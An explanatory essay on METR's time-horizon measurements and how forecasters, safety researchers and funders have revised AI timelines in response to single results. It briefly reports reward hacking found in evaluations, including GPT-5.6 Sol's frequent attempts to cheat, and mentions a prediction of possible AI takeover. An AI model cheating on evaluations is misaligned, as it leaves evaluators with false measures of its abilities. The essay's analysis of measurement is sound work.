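# Should Single Benchmark Results Set AI Timelines and Research Priorities?

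## What a headline benchmark number is and how METR's time horizon is calculated

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. AI companies and independent evaluators run models on benchmarks to compare them. Each evaluation produces scores on individual tasks, a margin of error, a list of assumptions and results on companion tests, but most people who hear of the evaluation hear only one figure. A headline number is that figure, quoted without its margin of error, assumptions or companion results.

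A typical one opens AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with David Rein of the evaluation group METR: Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the company Anthropic, has a "50% time horizon" of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The result as METR itself stated it was longer. It was around 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. (A 95% confidence interval is a range computed so that, if the method's assumptions hold, it would cover the true value in 95 of 100 repetitions.)

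Headline benchmark numbers matter because people use them to set their timelines. A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of ability. For example, someone might think AI has a 10% chance of being able to take over the coding work of an AI company by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2035. A forecast update is a change in that distribution after new evidence. Safety researchers and the foundations that fund them have reason to choose different projects if they expect such AI in three years rather than fifteen.

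METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California, that split off from another AI safety nonprofit in 2023. *How do you measure an AI boom?*, an April 2026 feature in The Indian Express, describes researchers and Wall Street investors poring over METR's chart of time horizons for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or tapering off.

### Why METR measures AI in human hours

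Models improve until they solve nearly everything on an ordinary benchmark, which is called saturation. Someone then builds a harder test, but its scores can't be compared with the old ones. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, a May 2025 explainer from Second Thoughts, says that no single test was both easy enough to measure GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs.

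METR places tasks of very different kinds on one scale, the time a skilled person needs to complete them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025, usually cited as Kwa et al.) defined the measure as the time humans typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's accompanying post of the same title (2025) gave two reasons for the choice. AI agents seemed to fail at stringing many steps together more than at any single step, and human time strongly predicted whether a model would succeed.

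### From timed tasks to a curve

METR estimates the time horizon from a collection of tasks called a task suite. Each task consists of written instructions and a program that scores the answer. Typical tasks are "implement this function" and "train this classifier". The original suite combined three collections. The shortest tasks were 66 single-step pieces of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. HCAST covers a wide range of intermediate lengths. It has 189 tasks in 78 families, across machine learning, cybersecurity, software engineering and general reasoning, and the original suite used 97 of those tasks, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). RE-Bench contains machine-learning research problems on which most human experts can make progress in eight hours.

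METR then pays people to do the tasks and times them. These baseliners are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average. *Efficiency vs Capability* gives their pay as $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour, with one bonus for succeeding and another for beating every other baseliner. In their reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report that a task typically gets about four attempts. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is the *n*th root of the *n* times multiplied together. For example, times of 1 hour and 4 hours give 2 hours, while the ordinary average would be 2.5. The result is the task's length, also called its human baseline.

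The speed bonus pushes the task lengths down, and so does leaving out failed attempts, since a task that someone gives up on after six hours is probably a long one. Using baseliners who are new to the project pushes the lengths up, and METR thinks they overestimate the time an expert needs for this reason. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable measured time and used an expert's estimate instead. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) points out that the next step nonetheless treats every length as exactly known.

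The next step is to test the models. A language model needs a scaffold for this work, which is software that gives it tools and passes the results back to it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR publishes its measurements, describes the process. Staff first adjust the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks. They then run the model six independent times on every task in a separate, larger set, with a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process. They score each run as a success or a failure, and how long the model worked is not part of the result. Reviewers also look for reward hacking, where a model gets the score without doing the work, and rescore those runs. The process takes at least one to two weeks.

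METR now has a long list of successes and failures, each with a human length beside it. For every model it fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 1:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the model succeeds and t is the length of the task. METR fits the other two quantities, h and β, so that the predicted probabilities match the recorded successes and failures as closely as possible. Tasks from large families get less weight, because a model tends to succeed or fail at similar tasks together.

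When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, with each doubling of task length multiplying the odds of success by 2^(−β). A model with a large β completes nearly every task shorter than its horizon and almost none longer, while a small β means that success declines slowly over a very wide range of lengths. The formula uses the logarithm of task length because the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, and on a log scale the step from one minute to two minutes is as large as the step from one hour to two hours.

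Nguyen and Fithian define the horizon for any curve of success against human time that falls steadily, whether or not it is logistic. The horizon at probability q is the task length at which the curve passes through q. They write METR's version with logarithms to base 2, so their slope is about 0.69 times the β used here. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied the method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, treats the logistic curve as a convenient form and the horizons as summaries that hold for one benchmark and one choice of human baseline. METR does not use release dates in the fit, but plots the finished horizons against them to produce the rising line on its chart.

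### One model, two headlines

METR also reports an 80% horizon, and it comes off the same curve. A success probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so β(log h − log t) must equal log 4 (natural logarithms throughout). Solving for t gives:

80% horizon = h · (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose a model has h = 12 hours and β = 0.6. Then 1/β is about 1.67, (1/4)^1.67 is about 0.099, and the 80% horizon is 0.099 times 720 minutes, or about 71 minutes. One newspaper could report that AI can do a day and a half of skilled work, and another that AI is dependable only up to a little over an hour. Both reports would be arithmetically correct and based on the same runs of the same model. The curve is more informative than either headline because it shows a success rate of 82% on one-hour tasks, 50% on twelve-hour tasks and 30% on forty-eight-hour tasks.

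Real pairs of 50% and 80% horizons have similar ratios. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, recorded METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.8.

The 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, so it isn't an independent check. The curve has only two adjustable quantities, and every run on every task affects both. In a note on the method's limits, one of the original paper's main authors at METR explains that a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a *lower* 80% horizon. The extra successes on long tasks flatten the curve, and a flatter curve crosses 80% at a shorter task length, even if the model did no worse on any short task.

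Horizons at higher reliabilities are even harder to measure. The example above would give a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, but no real data supports that figure. The same METR author estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled, and no existing suite meets those requirements.

### The versions of the suite and the published values

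The first suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31. METR also moved its tests to Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

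The change of suite raised GPT-5's estimated time horizon from 138 minutes to 214, a gain of 55%, without any change to the model. It lowered the estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 by 35%. METR correctly notes that the new estimates generally lie within the old intervals, but those intervals were wide.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the larger suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added a warning to its public page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) extended the suite again on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the additions as tasks estimated to take people far longer than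 the old ones, along with more open-ended tasks that call for judgment.

In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake that affects how to read its older figures. The mistake was in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less.

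The first five rows of the table below come from METR's January 2026 release. The value for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), which a METR researcher wrote two days after the correction. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* relays the result for Claude Mythos Preview, also an Anthropic model, from the news site The Decoder. METR (2026) found that its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depended heavily on how it handled the model's attempts to cheat. METR detected such attempts more often than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The last row comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which repeats a report in The Information about the November suite.

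| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Predates the March 2026 correction? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | Yes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min | Yes | METR |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min | Yes | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h | Yes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | Yes | METR |
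| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | No | Cotra |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | No | Metavert |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | depends on the treatment of cheating | – | No | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a human work week | not reported | No (November 2026 suite) | Faisal |

The rows in this table are not fully comparable. A 20% cut would lower Opus 4.5 from 5 hours 20 minutes to about 4 hours 16 minutes, making the jump to Opus 4.6 larger than the table shows. The GPT-6 Astra entry is the weakest because it comes from a second-hand press account, has no interval, and uses a different set of tasks. Even people at METR are careful with the recent values. Cotra writes that she does not take the 12 hours literally, since the suite has few very long tasks and the lengths of many of those are guesses. The order of magnitude still holds despite these problems,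 with GPT-4 at minutes in 2023 and the 2025 models at hours.

### What the figure does not mean

A 12-hour horizon refers to work that would take a person 12 hours. Many readers take it to mean that the model can work alone for 12 hours, but METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

The more serious mistake is to assume that a model can be trusted with any task shorter than its horizon. The model fails half the time on tasks at the horizon, and the one in the worked example fails almost one in five one-hour tasks. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more, because errors do serious harm or are hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the share of work that AI takes over. The METR author who wrote the note on limits expects the remaining failures to be more complicated, so each will take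 more human labour to fix.

A model's success "half the time" on tasks of a given length reflects both differences between tasks and inconsistent results on the same task. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The time horizon also depends on whose time is used for comparison and on the type of work. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knows the project would often be faster. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The same method gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves seeing and operating a computer screen. Each task must also be a single coherent piece of work, so METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand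 times.

Getting from a time horizon to a timeline takes a trend, a threshold and an argument that the threshold matters, and the measurement alone provides none of these. When the first paper came out, many people read it as confirmation that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years. Second Thoughts objected that the study provided little evidence about such AI, beyond some evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

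### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The other number that people often quote is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. It combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model, using item response theory. Psychologists developed this technique for exams, to estimate each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty together from the record of who solved what. Nguyen and Fithian see METR's method as a member of the same family, with the large difference that METR ties ability to human time while Epoch ties it to nothing outside the tests. That lets Epoch pool many benchmarks, but the points on its scale have no plain meaning. People still translate them into time horizons. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points went with one doubling of the 80% horizon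 among the models METR had measured. The index also produces headlines. When METR studied Anthropic's internal research that autumn, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* led its findings with a doubled pace of progress. This was based on an estimate that scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

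## How forecasters, funders and safety researchers have acted on single results

Forecasters leave the clearest record of how a result changes minds, because some publish their predicted dates and explain each revision. The AI Futures Project does this most fully. The small group's best-known members are Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes far more capable than people. The group's members usually state a forecast as a median, the date by which they think a milestone has a 50% chance of being reached.

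### The time horizon in the AI 2027 forecast

People disagree about how much METR's time-horizon graph influenced the AI 2027 scenario. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a sceptical essay on LessWrong, calls the time horizon the main input to the AI 2027 timelines forecast. But one of the scenario's authors told a reader that the graph had no effect on the team's timelines, because the team had formed its views and mostly finished writing before METR published the graph in March 2025.

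The dates support the author on the scenario itself. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts over time for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median was already 2027 when the group began its first draft in January 2024.

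The essay is more accurate about the forecast that accompanied the scenario. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. It used two methods, both of which drew on METR's data. The first extends METR's trend until the time horizon is long enough for such a coder. The second starts from RE-Bench, the machine-learning research problems in METR's suite, and adds up the months needed to close the gaps between solving those problems and doing the real job. The largest of these gaps was again the time horizon, which Lifland estimated would take 18 months to close and Jurkovic 16.

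The method based on METR's trend gave both authors, Lifland and Jurkovic, a median of 2027, but both forecast later dates. Lifland forecast 2030 because he put some weight on the model being wrong or incomplete, and Jurkovic forecast 2028. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch, whom the authors also asked, forecast 2033.

### Later dates while the horizons rose

Over the next nine months the group's forecasts moved later, even though METR's measured horizons kept getting longer. In May 2025 Lifland revised the trend-based method after readers criticised it, and its median moved from 2027 to 2029. In July he moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down ("downlift").

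That spring, a reader asked Kokotajlo whether METR's results for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had shortened his timelines. He answered that he would wait, since any acceleration would be clear by the summer. In August he moved his median forecast for AGI to the end of 2029, a day after talking with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

In December the AI Futures Project replaced its model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. The group attributed much of the difference to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up AI research in the years before it could do all the coding.

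Newspapers treated this as a retraction. Antena 3's Romanian version of a Guardian story was headlined *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end comes later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"). The AI Futures Project objected that the Guardian and several other papers had compared the single most likely year in the old forecast with a different kind of figure from the new one. They had also mistaken Lifland's default settings on the group's website for Kokotajlo's view. People who report a forecast can evidently leave out its range and assumptions, as they do with benchmark results.

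### The April 2026 update

In April 2026 the group instead moved its forecasts earlier. The milestone by then was the "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

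Most of the listed reasons come from METR's measurements. The forecasters switched to METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, released in January, and added results for three new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. They also lowered their estimates of the doubling time, which is how long the longest time horizon takes to double. Kokotajlo went from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5, because the trend was faster on the new suite, the new models had kept to it, and the two had re-examined the older data points.

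Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. He did this because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, not because of a measurement. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at four months per doubling. That is a substantial part of his shift of about a year and a half, although the group's model lets the doubling time change, so the real contribution may be different. Lifland's forecast moved about as far without his lowering the requirement.

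Opus 4.6 counted twice in Kokotajlo's forecast. Its measured horizon supported a faster trend, and his impression of the model led him to lower the threshold that trend had to reach. The measurement was weak evidence because its uncertainty interval was very wide.

The group gave other reasons too. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had passed $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release. The group graded events as moving at about 65% of the speed in *AI 2027*. Some researchers at AI companies whose judgment the group respects were still predicting automated AI research soon. But the group called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting the automation of coding.

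A February 2026 post on LessWrong used the same METR data to calculate that time horizons on the new suite were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. The author took the current rate to suggest a three-year median for AGI, but expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027 and warned that the fast trend might be an artefact of the tasks METR chooses.

Cotra, the METR researcher, changed one forecast after the Opus 4.6 result and kept another. In January 2026 she had guessed that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. After the result she guessed over 100 hours. Besides the headline number, she had looked at the individual tasks, where the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. She also considered demonstrations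 outside the suite, in which agents had written a web browser and a C compiler. Her probability that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026 stayed at 10%. She still doubted that AI had the research judgment and creativity for the job.

### August 2026, and forecasters who did not follow

By August the AI Futures Project was relying less on the time horizon, which it thought had "huge weaknesses" as a basis for forecasting a date. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about whether the trend will steepen. The group added two more forecasting methods. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the group gave the most weight, uses coding uplift, or how much AI speeds up the programmers at AI companies.

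All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, and the overall forecasts moved only slightly earlier. The forecasters found the agreement somewhat encouraging, but admitted they might have unconsciously picked inputs that confirmed what they already believed.

Uplift is also harder to measure than a time horizon. One of the group's main sources was Anthropic's surveys of its own staff, in which the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a median among 30 heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean from a later survey. Kokotajlo allowed for exaggeration and put the current uplift at 2 times.

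In another, smaller example from the August update, Lifland raised two of the forecasting model's settings because of a single evaluation. P-Zero Research had tested AI models for research taste, roughly the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, but the results were not yet public. Kokotajlo left his own settings alone because they were already about as high or higher.

Other forecasters could see the same METR chart, but their forecasts did not move in the same direction. Over about the same period, the median for "weakly general AI" on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, moved later. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute stayed near 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. These milestones differ from the automated coder, which may explain much of the gap between 2028 and 2050. That difference less easily explains why one group's dates moved earlier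 and another's moved later. More likely, the groups gave the measurements different weight or hardly used them.

### The November 2026 update

The biggest revision came on 10 November 2026 and had little to do with the time horizon. Five days earlier, METR had published its report on Anthropic, which included an estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used these figures to conclude, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was now speeding up progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in the group's most aggressive model run, which used Kokotajlo's settings.

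The milestone had changed again, to the "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the best human ones without AI. All six authors now thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They said the change had many sources, the biggest of which was METR's report.

Some of their supporting calculations don't use METR's estimate. Extrapolating from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is done by AI gives a date of late 2027, and extrapolating from workers' reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. The authors acknowledged that they had hurried and that the post might contain modelling errors, but they thought these were very unlikely to undermine its main conclusions.

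This forecast was also misreported. According to the summary attached to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a report on a Chinese news portal, the group had brought its forecast forward by five months. In the group's post, the estimated speed-up is five months ahead of the one in the *AI 2027* scenario. The forecasts moved much further, with Lifland's median for the superhuman AI researcher going from about 2030 to 2027.

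The table gives the main revisions for which the AI Futures Project recorded a reason.

| Date | Forecaster | Milestone | Old median | New median | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Lifland | AGI | 2060 | 2050 | Faster progress than he expected on the benchmarks MATH and MMLU |
| December 2024 | Lifland | AGI | 2035 | 2032 | Early versions of the group's model; high RE-Bench scores |
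| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2027 | 2028 | Mainly the argument about gaps between benchmarks and real work |
| July 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2031 | 2033 | Corrections to the model; "downlift" |
| November 2025 | Lifland | AGI | 2033 | 2035 | Intermediate results of the new model |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | METR's data; a lower horizon requirement; other evidence |
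| April 2026 | Lifland | Automated coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | METR's data; other evidence |
| November 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | 2027 | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic |
| November 2026 | Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2030 | 2027 | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic |

The rows don't form one series, because the milestones differ and because since August 2026 the group has forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible, a condition it had earlier left unclear. Many of the rows cite benchmark results, but many also cite changes to the group's own model, which account for most of the moves to later dates. The table also leaves out Kokotajlo's largest move since 2020. During that year his median moved from about 2050 to 2030, long before METR published any time horizons, and the group doesn't explain the change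 in its history.

The forecasters also influence one another. Kokotajlo's August 2025 revision followed a conversation with Greenblatt, and a year later he set his doubling time for coding uplift partly by deferring to Greenblatt and Lifland. Lifland attributes his mid-2024 move to 2035 at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. When several people in this circle shift after one METR release, their shifts should not be counted as fully independent judgments.

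### Safety researchers

METR's Anthropic report also influenced people outside the AI Futures Project. The blogger thezvi writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave three days of talks that month. Christiano predicted very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Thezvi agreed that timelines should shorten, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought many of the revisions were overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing their internal pace in public.

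After revising their dates, Lifland and colleagues argued that if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier development, ideally across the whole industry and then through an international agreement. This is about the clearest documented link between one evaluation and a recommendation for action. The group had already proposed such an agreement in its *AI 2040* plan, published before METR's report, but the report made the matter more urgent.

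Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its estimate of the probability that AI would fully automate AI research before the start of 2028, because METR's time-horizon trend implied that AI was unlikely to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability by then. It granted that steady growth in the horizon might justify a higher probability for 2033, but gave more weight to the absence of unusually fast progress in 2025.

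A later Redwood Research post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, reports a change of view in the opposite direction, towards faster progress that year. Its author had expected time horizons on large programming tasks with easily checked results to be about 4 times as long as on METR's suite, but they now appeared to be about 20 times as long. He was correcting a prediction about how far METR's number applies to other work, which is a more careful use of the number than taking a date directly from it.

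After METR published its first figure for Claude Opus 4.5, the comment *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed* argued that the result did not call for a revision, because the jump was small enough to be due to chance. Compared with Opus 4 and o3, the new figure implied a doubling time of roughly five to seven months, hardly faster than METR's long-run trend.

Revising a probability is a much smaller step than switching research projects. The boldest claim that researchers do switch comes from a December 2025 LessWrong post, which complained that the AI safety community "makes huge updates in timelines, and research priorities" based on METR's chart. The complaint may well be fair, since the updates to timelines are easy to find. But the post doesn't name a project that anyone started or abandoned because of the chart, so on research priorities it is evidence only of what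 one observer believed.

Joel Becker, a member of METR's technical staff, told Sky News that he had stopped paying into a pension since understanding the trend in AI development. This is the most concrete change of plan, but it was a personal decision based on the whole trend rather than a single result. It is weak evidence of how he or METR choose their research.

### Funders

There is little public evidence of how funders have acted on single results. Large grantmakers such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) seem not to have published anything like the AI Futures Project's updates, with a named result for each change of plan. The same appears to be true of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers. They may still discuss METR's chart constantly in private, and a foundation that expects AI to automate research within two years has obvious reasons to spend differently,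 but those reasons don't show that any foundation has changed its grants.

Evidence about commercial investors is no better. The December 2025 complaint reports a suspicion, based on "many anecdotes", that the chart had influenced significant investment decisions, but its writer admitted to never having been in any of the boardrooms. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026), which carries the Sky News report, mentions markets moving on small changes in AI assessments but doesn't identify a trade or a price. None of this shows that a single benchmark result has redirected a known sum of money.

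### Why one graph spreads

METR's chart is unusually easy to understand because it uses human time. Most people know what an hour or a day of work is, but not what three more points on a capabilities index would mean. Cotra considers human time the most useful framework for making benchmark performance intuitive. METR also adds points as it measures new models, and a newspaper can report each addition as news in one sentence, without explaining any of the tasks.

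METR's finding is often misstated. Coast FM reported that, according to METR, AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The time horizon doubles over that period, but METR's method doesn't show that a model with a two-hour horizon is twice as good as one with a one-hour horizon. In the same report, Coast FM described the tech world as hanging on each update to the graph, and the reaction to Opus 4.6 as going from feverish to panicked. It also quoted Becker's warning that METR was "increasingly nervous about the measurements", and explained that METR was struggling to find hard enough tasks.

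The chart has also reached policymakers. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for people who work in government, foxphilip argues that the chart is arguably the indicator a busy policymaker should follow if they can follow only one. He calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a large review of research on AI capabilities and risks. He advises watching the slope and not worrying about whether the latest model's horizon is 12 hours or 16. This is sensible about individual points, but it makes the slope the new number to focus on. He then extends the trend, which would have AI managing a week's work in 2028, a month's in 2029 and a year's in 2031.

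The chart's influence on policy is less certain. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* states that the AI 2027 forecast reached millions of people, including the Vice President of the United States. Antena 3 reported only that JD Vance appeared to refer to AI 2027 in a May 2025 interview, while talking about the AI arms race with China. Even if he did mean AI 2027, that would connect him to a scenario that was mostly finished before METR's chart came out.

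## Checking what the number measures

Forecasters who change their dates after a METR release assume that the time horizon reflects ability in the real research and engineering that their forecasts are about. That is an assumption about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that people take it to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where nobody can observe personality or reasoning directly, so test developers have to give reasons for thinking that scores track the trait.

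*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task that stands in for it and a metric that scores the task. In the GSM8K benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the model's answer exactly matches the correct one. Any of these parts can be flawed. For example, some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a maths exam that candidates sit without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't show how well a model handles larger numbers, which language models struggle with.

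Twenty-nine experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, 32.4% of the articles compared results with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. These percentages are rough because reviewers who coded the same article agreed only moderately. They also reflect what designers argued in print, so a benchmark may be valid even if its designers published no evidence of validity.

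METR does better than most of these. It times people on its tasks, publishes confidence intervals and lists ways in which its tasks differ from real work. But in the discussion under *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a member of the METR team ranked the paper's claims by confidence. They were most confident in an exponential trend on METR's own tasks, then in the precise doubling time, then in the exact horizons. They were least confident about how far any of it carries over to "real" software work, which is what forecasters care about most.

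### Tidy tasks and automatic scoring

Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes the most detailed case against the time horizon. It begins with differences that METR itself had listed between its tasks and real work. Automatic scoring leaves little room for open-ended goals or value judgments. The agent works alone in an environment that changes little except through its own actions, rarely has to economise on a limited resource, and can usually recover from a single mistake.

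METR turned such differences into 16 "messiness" factors and used them to score every task of a minute or longer. On the messier half of the tasks, no model in the 2025 paper succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks this should have been METR's main result, since METR accepts that messier tasks are closer to real work.

The 30% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. It is a raw success rate, so it reflects the length of the messier tasks as well as their messiness. It also describes the models of early 2025, when the best had a time horizon of about an hour. And because a program scored even the messier half of the tasks, they leave out part of what makes real work hard.

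Real work often comes without the information that a benchmark task supplies. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, asked why people still wrote their own emails when AI could supposedly do hour-long tasks. Models already wrote reasonable emails faster than any person, but to answer a message about a possible job or an earlier conversation, the writer has to know what was discussed, when they are free and what they want. Ho concluded that METR's paper does not show that AI can do most of what people do in an hour, though he accepted it as evidence of exponential improvement on the kind of work that software benchmarks cover.

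Human time may also be a poor guide to what AI finds difficult. Ho relays a comparison with chess, where a similar analysis would have given the computers of the early 1990s time horizons of hours or days. The conversion from chess ratings to hours is speculative, but nobody would now take those machines' chess as evidence about office work. The METR author who wrote the note on the method's limits gives a less expected example from software. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price didn't correlate with a model's success rate, though price should be a decent proxy for the hours involved. The METR author still doesn't know why.

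AI agents' results can look very different when experts judge the work instead of an automatic scorer. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which frontier agents were given the questions behind two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them because of poor or synthetic data, and both runs ended with less than half the API budget spent. The test had only two cases, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Still, the agents failed because of poor judgment, which a pass-or-fail program hardly tests. Newsroom America reports a similar finding from METR's November 2026 update, in which METR staff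 judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

None of this yet shows that the trend is wrong. A commenter on Ho's essay predicted that benchmarks closer to economic value would be harder by a constant factor but would improve at similar rates. If so, using tidy tasks overstates today's horizon but not how fast it is growing.

### Whose hours

Witkin's more serious objections are to the human baselines. METR recruited the people who attempted the tasks mainly through its employees' professional networks. For HCAST, which supplies most of the tasks longer than a minute, 140 people made 563 attempts. The 2025 paper used 286 successful attempts on 97 of these tasks, or about three per task, and one person often made several of those attempts. Witkin argues that METR can't call the result the time a task takes "humans".

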